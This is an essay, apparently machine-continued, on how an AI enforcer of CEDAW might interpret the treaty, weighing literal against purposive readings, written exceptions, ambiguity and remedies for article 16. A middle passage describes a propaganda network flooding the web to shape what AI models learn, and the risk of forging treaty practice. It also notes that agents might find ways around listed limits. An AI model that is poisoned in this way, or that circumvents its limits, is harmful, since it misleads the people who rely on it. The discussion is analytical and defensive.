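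Reading CEDAW to cover violence against women serves the treaty's purpose well, because a woman who is afraid to go home can hardly take part in public life as an equal. The text supports this reading less clearly, since a beating is not obviously the kind of "distinction" based on sex that article 1 describes. The reading also did not need the parties' approval. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a state's silence about an expert committee's interpretation should not be presumed to mean acceptance.

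The European Court limits its approach by leaving states some latitude, called the margin of appreciation. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), it let Britain seize a schoolbook that gave frank advice about sex, because European countries had no common view of morals and national authorities were better placed to judge. The margin tends to narrow as national laws become more alike. In 1998 the court allowed Austria to pay a parental leave allowance only to mothers, because European states had no common standard. By 2012 most of them offered parental leave to both parents, and the court ruled that Russia could not deny it to a male soldier while granting it to women in the same position.

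The margin of appreciation is latitude that a court grants openly and can later withdraw. An AI enforcer could grant something similar, but a test based on what most parties do would suit CEDAW badly, because governments would get the most latitude where discrimination is most widespread and could keep it by changing nothing.

### Equal pay and three purposes

Suppose an enforcer has to apply article 11(1)(d) of CEDAW, which gives women the right to equal pay for work of equal value, in Denmark. Kleven, Landais and Søgaard found in *Children and Gender Inequality* (2019) that having children creates a long-run earnings gap of about 20 per cent between Danish women and men. Much of this gap comes from mothers working fewer hours or leaving the workforce. Employers may not cause this, and those who do may still pay women and men equally for the same work. That part of the gap therefore probably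 doesn't breach the article as worded.

Applying the purpose stated in CEDAW's preamble would demand more of states. The preamble calls for "the maximum participation of women on equal terms with men in all fields" and for a change in the traditional roles of both sexes. To achieve this, an enforcer might order Denmark to provide more childcare or reserve more leave for fathers. Yet article 11(2)(c) asks states only to "encourage" childcare and similar services. Under the Vienna rules, that verb is part of the context, so it should restrain the enforcer. But if states had told the enforcer simply to achieve the treaty's purpose, it might ignore that wording. It would also have to choose among purposes, since the preamble also endorses general and complete disarmament and a new international economic order.

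Some governments privately wanted to win approval without changing much. If that were the purpose of article 11, passing an equal pay law would be enough, and nobody would need to check what women earned. The Vienna rules give this motive almost no weight, because interpretation depends on the parties' common intention as expressed in the text, and a motive that a government kept to itself is not part of that. Even if the negotiating records showed that delegates expected weak supervision, that would be a prediction about enforcement, not a meaning of the word "equal".

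Governments' conduct suggests a third possible purpose. They have tolerated unequal pay at home and abroad for decades, so perhaps they now treat the clause as an aspiration. But under Article 31(3)(b), later practice counts only if it "establishes the agreement of the parties" about what the treaty means, and a breach alone does not establish that. A government that answers criticism by promising to do better accepts that the duty exists. The International Court reasoned similarly about customary law in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States.

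The strike opinion makes the argument from tolerated breaches look even weaker. Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* describes a "culture of recognition" of the right to strike that had gradually grown within the ILO. The judges still found no agreed practice, because states' views conflicted. Years of quietly underpaying women should not establish an agreed practice either, since years of open recognition did not.

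Governments can loosen a treaty through practice when they openly take the same position. Miles describes a 2019 award in which a tribunal read a limit on investors' claims into the North American Free Trade Agreement because Canada, Mexico and the United States had each argued for it at some point. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the Security Council's permanent members for important decisions, but the Council has long let decisions pass when one of them abstains. The International Court of Justice accepted this practice in 1971.

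If CEDAW's parties faced certain enforcement, they would have good reason to try the same thing. They could jointly declare that work has "equal value" only if the job title is the same, and so recover much of their slack without amending the treaty. One obstacle, which Miles notes, is the International Law Commission's presumption that parties who agree on a reading mean to interpret their treaty, not to change it. Another is that getting 189 governments to agree on an interpretation is much harder than getting three to agree, and each would have to defend the narrower reading in public.

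### Does consent to the words include their purpose?

States wrote the Vienna rules ten years before they adopted CEDAW, so governments that ratified CEDAW had fair warning that its purpose would guide how it was interpreted. Governments also often choose general words because they expect circumstances to change. In 2009 the International Court of Justice held that an 1858 treaty allowing Costa Rica to use a river "for purposes of commerce" covered boats carrying tourists. The court reasoned that when states put a general term in a treaty with no end date, they presumably expect its meaning to develop. CEDAW has no end date either, and "discrimination" is a very general term.

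But governments also bargain over how far they will go towards a shared aim. A state that agreed to "encourage" childcare accepted the aim but limited its duty to encouragement. If an enforcer treats the aim as a separate duty, it removes the limit that may have persuaded the state to join. Judge Peter Tomka made a similar objection in the strike case. He thought the treaty protected the formation, autonomy and internal administration of unions but not particular kinds of collective action.

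The governments that joined CEDAW accepted that a committee would interpret the treaty according to its purpose, but that committee could only make recommendations. Their acceptance is fair evidence that they agreed to let purpose settle the meaning of unclear words, but much weaker evidence that they agreed to an enforcer that would pursue equality by whatever means worked and penalise them if they refused.

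### How treaty-following agents would interpret

An agent that refuses to break a treaty needs a way to decide what the treaty means. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states could write special rules of interpretation for such agents, let a court or arbitral body make the final decision, or have the agents apply the default Vienna rules of interpretation.

Under the default rules, an agent would need a text that states its purpose clearly, because an agent given only a list of limits may find ways around them. It would also need up-to-date records of what the parties had agreed and done since. Negotiating records would be harder to get, as they are often scattered and are closed for nearly all Council of Europe treaties.

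Fake evidence could be a bigger problem. The article describes a pro-Russian network of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 articles a day, probably to influence what AI models learn. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least a third of the time. If later practice helps to determine what a treaty means, a government could change its obligations without the other parties' consent by planting enough false reports of practice. The article suggests letting agents rely only on authenticated records.

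States could also depart from the Vienna rules by agreement. They could define important terms in unusual detail, or tell each agent to follow the practice of other treaty-following agents. A single agent might make tens or hundreds of thousands of decisions a year, so the agents together would leave a large record that outsiders would find hard to forge. The agents' readings would converge, but they might converge on a mistake. If thousands of agents misread "equal value" in the same way, each could cite the others as evidence that it was right.

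An arbitral body would keep the final decision with people. It could rule on both actual disputes and hypothetical cases, and agents could work out further answers from its rulings. Because it could later rule differently, states would not be tied to one reading forever. According to the article, states might withdraw if the body strayed too far from what they intended, and existing treaties may already have interpreters who would resist a rival.

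This seems the best of the three options for CEDAW, because choosing between the treaty's purposes is a political decision, and whoever makes it should answer to the parties. It also lets governments regain leeway, because they could appoint cautious members or block appointments, as the United States did at the World Trade Organization.

Better instructions could remove some disagreements before they reached such a body. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making AI systems apply written rules more consistently. One rewrote ambiguous rules, and the other gave the systems interpretive principles like those judges use. Both made judgements more consistent across 5,000 scenarios drawn from real chatbot conversations. But systems can be consistent and still wrong, and telling them to follow a rule's purpose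 helps only if people have agreed on what that purpose is.

### Situations nobody had in mind

*Convergent Flexibility* (Canfil, 2026) gives reason to doubt a common argument for purposive application, that words chosen in 1979 cannot cover what drafters did not foresee. The paper distinguishes general words, which cover a broad category, from vague ones, whose boundaries are unclear. The 1925 Geneva Protocol on chemical weapons has about 350 words and covered new weapons for five decades. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention runs to more than 200 pages, yet states had to amend it to cover novichok nerve agents, which required the agreement of the country that had invented them.

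Canfil also ran an experiment in which 450 national security lawyers wrote advice on whether a treaty covered an imaginary technology. Canfil varied the treaty's wording, how new the technology was, and whether the client government wanted permission to use it. General wording helped the lawyers reach the same advice, even when the technology was new and their clients' interests gave them reason to disagree.

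A literal enforcer could handle some cases the drafters didn't foresee. If an employer's software marks down women's job applications, the general wording of articles 1 and 11 covers it without any appeal to purpose, although nobody had such software in 1979. The phrase "appropriate measures" is vague, so Canfil's theory predicts continuing disputes over it.

Lawyers can understand a new nerve agent, but Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* considers options that people could not understand at all. Nobody can give an example of such an option, so Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants and do what the ants want, as the ants' own concepts define it. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on farms and release them next to the colonies. The ants could not have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm.

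Two of the other stories resemble the choice between applying values literally and applying them according to their purpose. In one, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred and never alter it, even though the ants might have liked slightly different hills on other planets. In the other, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything that humans do. It studies the ants' behaviour and what little they can communicate. Its members disagree, and the council ends up accelerating some ants to nearly the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood such options would no longer be the same creatures.

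An AI that enforced CEDAW according to its purpose could face the council's problem if it found ways to achieve equality that no government had imagined. The preamble sets women's full participation as a goal, but it doesn't establish whether people would accept the means. If the enforcer looked to governments' behaviour for guidance, as the council looks to the ants', it might conclude from forty years of breaches that they wanted a treaty nobody applied. Its attempt to learn what states really want would then bring back the private purpose that the Vienna rules exclude.

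Conitzer's analogy assumes an AI as far above people as people are above ants, and a less extreme system could explain its options and ask people which they want. Most of CEDAW's requirements are also familiar, such as letting a mother pass on her nationality to her children. The problem would arise mainly with broad aims like changing the traditional roles of men and women, where an enforcer could do the most with powers people did not understand.

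The table compares the two approaches in their pure forms. An enforcer that followed the Vienna rules would fall between them.

| | Literal application | Purposive application |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability | High where the words are precise, low where they are vague | Lower, unless earlier rulings have settled the purpose and its limits |
| Fidelity to consent | Keeps to the words states accepted, even when the result would have surprised them | Keeps to the stated aim, but may override limits that states bargained for |
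| New situations | General words can cover them; precise lists leave gaps | Covers more of them, with a greater risk of remedies nobody wanted |
| Power of the interpreter | Limited to meanings the words can bear | Much greater, because the interpreter chooses the purpose and how far to pursue it |
| Remaining slack | Loopholes and undemanding readings of vague duties | Little under the preamble's purpose; more if the enforcer grants a margin of appreciation or the parties agree on a looser reading |

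## Could states agree on values they knew would be enforced?

However an enforcer interpreted CEDAW, it would remove most of the leeway that governments never wrote down. Governments could then write the leeway they want into the treaty, instead of refusing to agree on demanding values or agreeing on much less, as they would on the argument under test. Japan, for example, requires married couples to share a surname and has no reservation to article 16 of CEDAW, which covers marriage and the family. If it expected enforcement, it could ask for an exception that would let its registrars carry on as before.

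### Asking for an exception in public

One advantage of leaving an exception unwritten is that nobody has to defend it. No Indonesian minister has had to ask other governments to approve a clause permitting polygamy. Some ministers would rather change the law than make that request, which is the best argument for requiring them to ask. Others would find the request popular at home and then have a public position to protect.

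Written exceptions also encourage other states to ask for their own. If negotiators let Indonesia keep polygamy, the Philippines can ask to keep its limits on divorce, and each exception makes the next one harder to refuse. A written exception covers only what its drafters thought of, whereas tacit tolerance of noncompliance gives a government leeway on any issue.

The most serious worry is that writing an exception down makes the conduct it allows respectable. In 1987 an Israeli commission under Moshe Landau, a former Supreme Court president, found that security service interrogators had used force on suspects for years and lied about it in court. The commission condemned the lying but recommended allowing "a moderate measure of physical pressure" under written guidelines, and the government agreed. Interrogators used such methods on many Palestinian detainees over the next decade. But lawyers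 could now challenge a policy that the state admitted to, and in 1999 the Supreme Court ruled that the service had no authority to use these methods.

The written exception protected the abuse for twelve years, but it also gave the abuse's opponents something to challenge in court. In an enforced treaty, an exception might only protect the abuse. If the enforcer had to honour every exception, no court could strike one down, so it would matter a great deal whether exceptions expired.

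### Agreeing on the rule but not the reason

Governments may need less latitude if they can agree on a rule without agreeing on why it is right. Sunstein (1994), in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, calls this an "incompletely theorized agreement" and thinks law in a divided society depends on it. For example, people can pass the same law to protect endangered species even if some support it out of duty to nature, others for the sake of ecological stability, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine.

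People who support a rule for different reasons should still be able to agree on it when they know it will be enforced. A Saudi cleric may oppose forced marriage because he thinks Islamic law requires the bride's consent, and a Swedish social democrat because she thinks every woman should run her own life. Both want the ban, and the enforcer doesn't need their reasons to apply it.

Sunstein also describes the opposite kind of incomplete agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires. American legislators created regulatory agencies by agreeing that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable", and left the details to people outside the agreement. Most of article 16 works this way. Governments agreed that spouses should have "the same rights and responsibilities" without settling what that meant for polygamy, surnames or child custody. They can ignore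 the Committee's answers to those questions, but an enforcer would change their family law to fit its own.

Negotiators could try to settle such questions in advance, but they might fail. Stephen Breyer helped write the American federal sentencing guidelines before he joined the Supreme Court, and Sunstein quotes him on why the drafters relied on past practice instead of working out a rational scheme. Breyer said that good arguments pointed in opposite directions, and that people who tried to rank crimes by the punishment they deserved would produce different lists. If negotiators relied on past practice in family law, they would write existing discrimination into the treaty.

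### Words chosen to mean two things

Diplomats call it constructive ambiguity when they choose words that each side can read in its own way, as Italy's parties did over marriage. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, examines UN Security Council Resolution 1441, which all fifteen members supported in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation. The resolution gave Iraq a final chance to disarm and threatened "serious consequences", but did not expressly authorise war or expressly require another vote first. When the United States and Britain invaded four months later, they said they had the Council's authority, which France and Russia denied.

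Byers thinks the members knew the text would support both positions. He cites reports that, shortly before the invasion, the French ambassador advised Washington to skip a further resolution and rely on its own interpretation. He also suggests that opponents of the war accepted the ambiguity because it might delay the invasion and because, if the invasion came anyway, it would let the Americans claim to be following the rules on the use of force, which would damage those rules less than open defiance.

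Ambiguity can also come from differences between two language versions of a text. After the Six Day War of 1967, the Security Council called on Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", but the French text refers to *the* occupied territories, which suggests all of them. According to the French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, whom Byers quotes, some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French.

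An enforcer would have to decide whether "territories" meant all of them, and one side would lose. Both sides might still sign if each thought its own reading would probably win. Suppose each state gains 10 if the enforcer adopts its reading and loses 10 if it does not. If each thinks it has a 60 per cent chance of winning, each expects to gain 2 and both sign, although their estimates cannot both be right. But this would not work if the enforcer answered questions in advance, like the language model in Kieffaber's imagined country, because one state would learn that it was going to lose.

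States could forbid the enforcer to interpret ambiguous clauses, or tell it not to enforce any clause with two plausible readings. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, refusing to enforce an incomplete contract is itself a rule about what the parties owe. Under such a rule, vague wording would be the easiest exception for a government to get, because the government would never have to say what the exception was for.

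However, vague wording can come to favour one side. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property lets members exclude plants from patents but also requires them to protect plant varieties. Byers expects the duty to protect to prevail in later talks because the agreement as a whole is meant to strengthen intellectual property rights. An enforcer that interpreted treaties by their purpose would probably resolve CEDAW's ambiguities in favour of equality, so a government that wanted latitude would be unwise to rely on those ambiguities.

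Ambiguity can also do harm after the signing. Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, studied the water agreement in the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan. The treaty did not say how the two countries would share a shortage, and when a drought came in 1999, Israel's plan to reduce deliveries set off a dispute.

### Trying the remedies on article 16

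Governments that would refuse strict enforcement of the whole of article 16 might accept part of it, or all of it on softer terms.

States that knew their promises would be enforced could promise less. In *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, Bajgar and Horenovsky (2022) propose a treaty built on negative rights, which protect people from interference. Examples include the rights to life and property and the right not to be tortured. They expect more disagreement over positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as an education. Like Sunstein, they want governments to agree on the protections without agreeing on the religion or philosophy behind them. Courts or commissions would decide what each right meant in practice, with some room for regional differences, and the parties could add rights as consensus grew.

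However, this treaty would restrain AI systems and the organisations that build or run them. Bajgar and Horenovsky argue that even authoritarian governments would support it, because nobody wants dangerous AI violating rights in their streets. That is plausible, but the same governments may not support a list that restrains their own police.

If article 16 were reduced to a list of prohibitions, it would keep the bans on forced marriage and child marriage and might add one on violence by a spouse, but it would lose equal rights in divorce, guardianship and the choice of surname. States could dispute even this short list, since India's criminal code of 2023 kept the rule that a husband who forces sex on his adult wife generally does not commit rape. A short list also doesn't guarantee a large membership. Fewer than 60 states have joined a 1962 UN convention that asked them only to require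 the spouses' consent, register marriages and set a minimum age of their own choosing. Some states may have thought that CEDAW made the convention unnecessary, but its small membership is still evidence against the idea that thin treaties attract many states.

Delaying enforcement of some rules would leave the treaty's text intact. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the main chemicals, and every UN member eventually joined. An enforcer could likewise apply the rules on consent and child marriage at once, and those on divorce and guardianship after 20 years. A woman who was 25 when the treaty began would then be 45 before she could divorce on equal terms. For a government that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year, a 20-year delay reduces the present burden of a permanent duty by about 45 per cent. At 10 per cent a year, the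 reduction is about 85 per cent. The most short-sighted governments would therefore sign most readily and leave their successors to comply with the delayed rules.

A human-run body with power to pardon breaches or suspend enforcement could spare a government that was reforming in good faith. The UN Security Council already has a similar power over the International Criminal Court, whose investigations and prosecutions it can halt for twelve months at a time. In 2002 and 2003, under American pressure, it did so to shield peacekeepers whose countries had not joined the court. In 2013 African governments asked it to suspend the cases against Kenya's leaders, but the proposal failed. A body that could pardon breaches of article 16 would probably favour the powerful too. The treaty could limit this by requiring the body to publish its reasons, and by letting it suspend a penalty but not the finding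 of a breach.

Many governments would also want a withdrawal clause, which CEDAW lacks, before they accepted an enforcer. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most of their exit terms covered withdrawal by a single state. For a treaty limiting AI development, Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice.

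Those terms suit a danger that research might reduce. But if an agreement on family law lasted for a fixed period, opponents of reform could wait for it to expire, and a quick exit would let a government leave as soon as enforcement became uncomfortable. A five-year notice period would usually include an election and would give women more protection.

Aarne and Petrie describe a way to amend rules built into AI chips that could also work for treaties. The rules would expire unless states renewed them, and if states could not agree on new ones, the chips could fall back on a permanent baseline comparable to a bill of rights. For article 16, the baseline could be the ban on forced marriage, while the rules on guardianship would lapse every fifteen years unless the parties renewed them. The parties could then correct mistakes, but if renewal needed too many votes, a few governments could block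 it to extract concessions from the rest.

Payment is the only remedy that could leave article 16 intact from the first day. States leading in AI could offer other states, even rivals, the kind of benefit-sharing deal that *Treaty-Following AI* discusses. This would raise b, the benefit of membership in the joining rule. A large enough share might persuade Niger to confront customs that it once said no act of authority could abolish. It would do less to persuade Saudi Arabia, which is already rich, or the leading states, which would be paying. If Niger then broke the treaty and lost its share, the women the treaty was supposed to protect would become poorer.

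### A text that rivals might sign

Combining these remedies might bring in governments as different as those of Sweden, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. The table sets out one possible bargain.

| Subject | What the enforcer would require | Timing and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Consent and child marriage | Free consent from both spouses, and no marriage under 16 | At once, with no exceptions; the age rises to 18 after ten years |
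| Property | Each spouse owns and controls what he or she earns or brings to the marriage | After five years, with no exceptions |
| Divorce and guardianship | The same grounds for husbands and wives where the law allows divorce, and an equal say for mothers and fathers | After 20 years; a state may exempt a named law for ten years at a time, and must defend each renewal in public |
| Surnames and other family rights | A public report and answers to questions | No penalty |

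The rule on property is a smaller concession than it looks, because Islamic law has long let a wife own property separately, while English law gave most of a wife's property to her husband until the late nineteenth century. The rule on consent has a less obvious difficulty. Saudi law requires the bride's consent but also has a male guardian conclude the marriage, so negotiators would have to say whether he could refuse. The words "where the law allows divorce" might win over the Philippines, but they would exclude the wives there who most need a way out of their marriages.

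Sweden could reasonably object that this is much less than governments have already promised. In response, the parties could keep CEDAW alongside the new treaty, with the Committee reviewing the rest as it does now. Campaigners could still cite the broader promises. The danger is that everyone would then see the unenforced promises as optional, although most governments already treat some of them that way.

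### When staying out protects nothing

So far, a government that disliked the terms could refuse to join. Article 34 of the Vienna Convention protects that choice by providing that a treaty creates no duties for a state without its consent. But the members might build an enforcer powerful enough to govern non-members, and tell it to do so.

A state outside the treaty would then bear c, the burden of complying, without receiving b. In the invented example, all ten states would join if enforcement were certain, although only four would have joined freely. Membership would not show whether a state accepted the treaty's values.

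A state could gain by refusing to agree only before the enforcer existed, and only if it could cause trouble. The United States or China could withhold chips, build a rival system or threaten force, but Tonga could do none of these. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto over any shared rules for AI chips, and suggest that smaller states might share a veto as a bloc. They also think states falling behind in AI may press their demands early, while their armies and economies still give them leverage. Family law would be a minor item in such negotiations, and a government could easily trade part of article 16 for a concession on missiles.

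A government that failed to get acceptable terms would have good reason to stop the project, by sabotage if necessary, since it would have no later chance to refuse. An enforcer that governed only the states that joined would give governments much less reason to do so.

Finke expects members of a treaty limiting AI to press other states to sign, because dangerous AI development anywhere could endanger all of humanity. That is a strong reason for pressure, but it does not apply to divorce law.

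Consent given under such pressure would probably still be legally valid. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the UN Charter. When the convention was negotiated in the late 1960s, many developing countries wanted economic and political pressure to void a treaty too, but the conference only condemned such pressure in a separate declaration. A government that signed because the enforcer would govern it anyway would therefore probably be bound, even though its signature would be poor evidence of shared values.

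Arguably, what these governments want should also matter little. Afghan girls never consented to Taliban rule, and a government that can no longer let men marry them by force has lost nothing it was entitled to. This argument is persuasive for forced marriage because the girl herself has refused. It weakens as the list of duties grows, since many women, who would not have been consulted, would also reject an outsider's view of divorce or family roles.

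### More agreement, or thinner agreement

*Treaty-Following AI* argues that reliable commitments make more agreements possible. Optimists can extend this argument to human rights and say that states might agree on more than they do today. If every promise were reliable, governments could trade across subjects. One could reform its family law in return for a share of AI's benefits, and another could pay for security guarantees. The gains might be so large that few governments would give them up to protect a rule on guardianship. Reformers in office could tell their opponents that the treaty left them no choice. Governments would also have to defend each exception in public every ten years, so exceptions should become rarer.

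Pessimists can reply that governments would go through article 16 line by line, with help from AI systems, and strike out whatever they did not already do. The only prohibitions left would be on acts that hardly any government defends in public. The states that built the enforcer would write their own exemptions and choose who could grant pardons, and the rest would sign because they would gain nothing by refusing. Even the broader promises in CEDAW would be weakened, because a campaigner who quoted one would be told that the world's governments had considered enforcing it and decided not to.

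The optimists are probably right about arms and dangerous AI. The pessimists have the better case on the family, because governments gain little from one another's reforms and it isn't obvious who would pay for them. But even a minimal treaty could do a lot of good if the enforcer made every state obey it. UNICEF has estimated that about 12 million girls marry before 18 each year, more than three decades after most of the world's governments promised in CEDAW that child marriage would have no legal effect.
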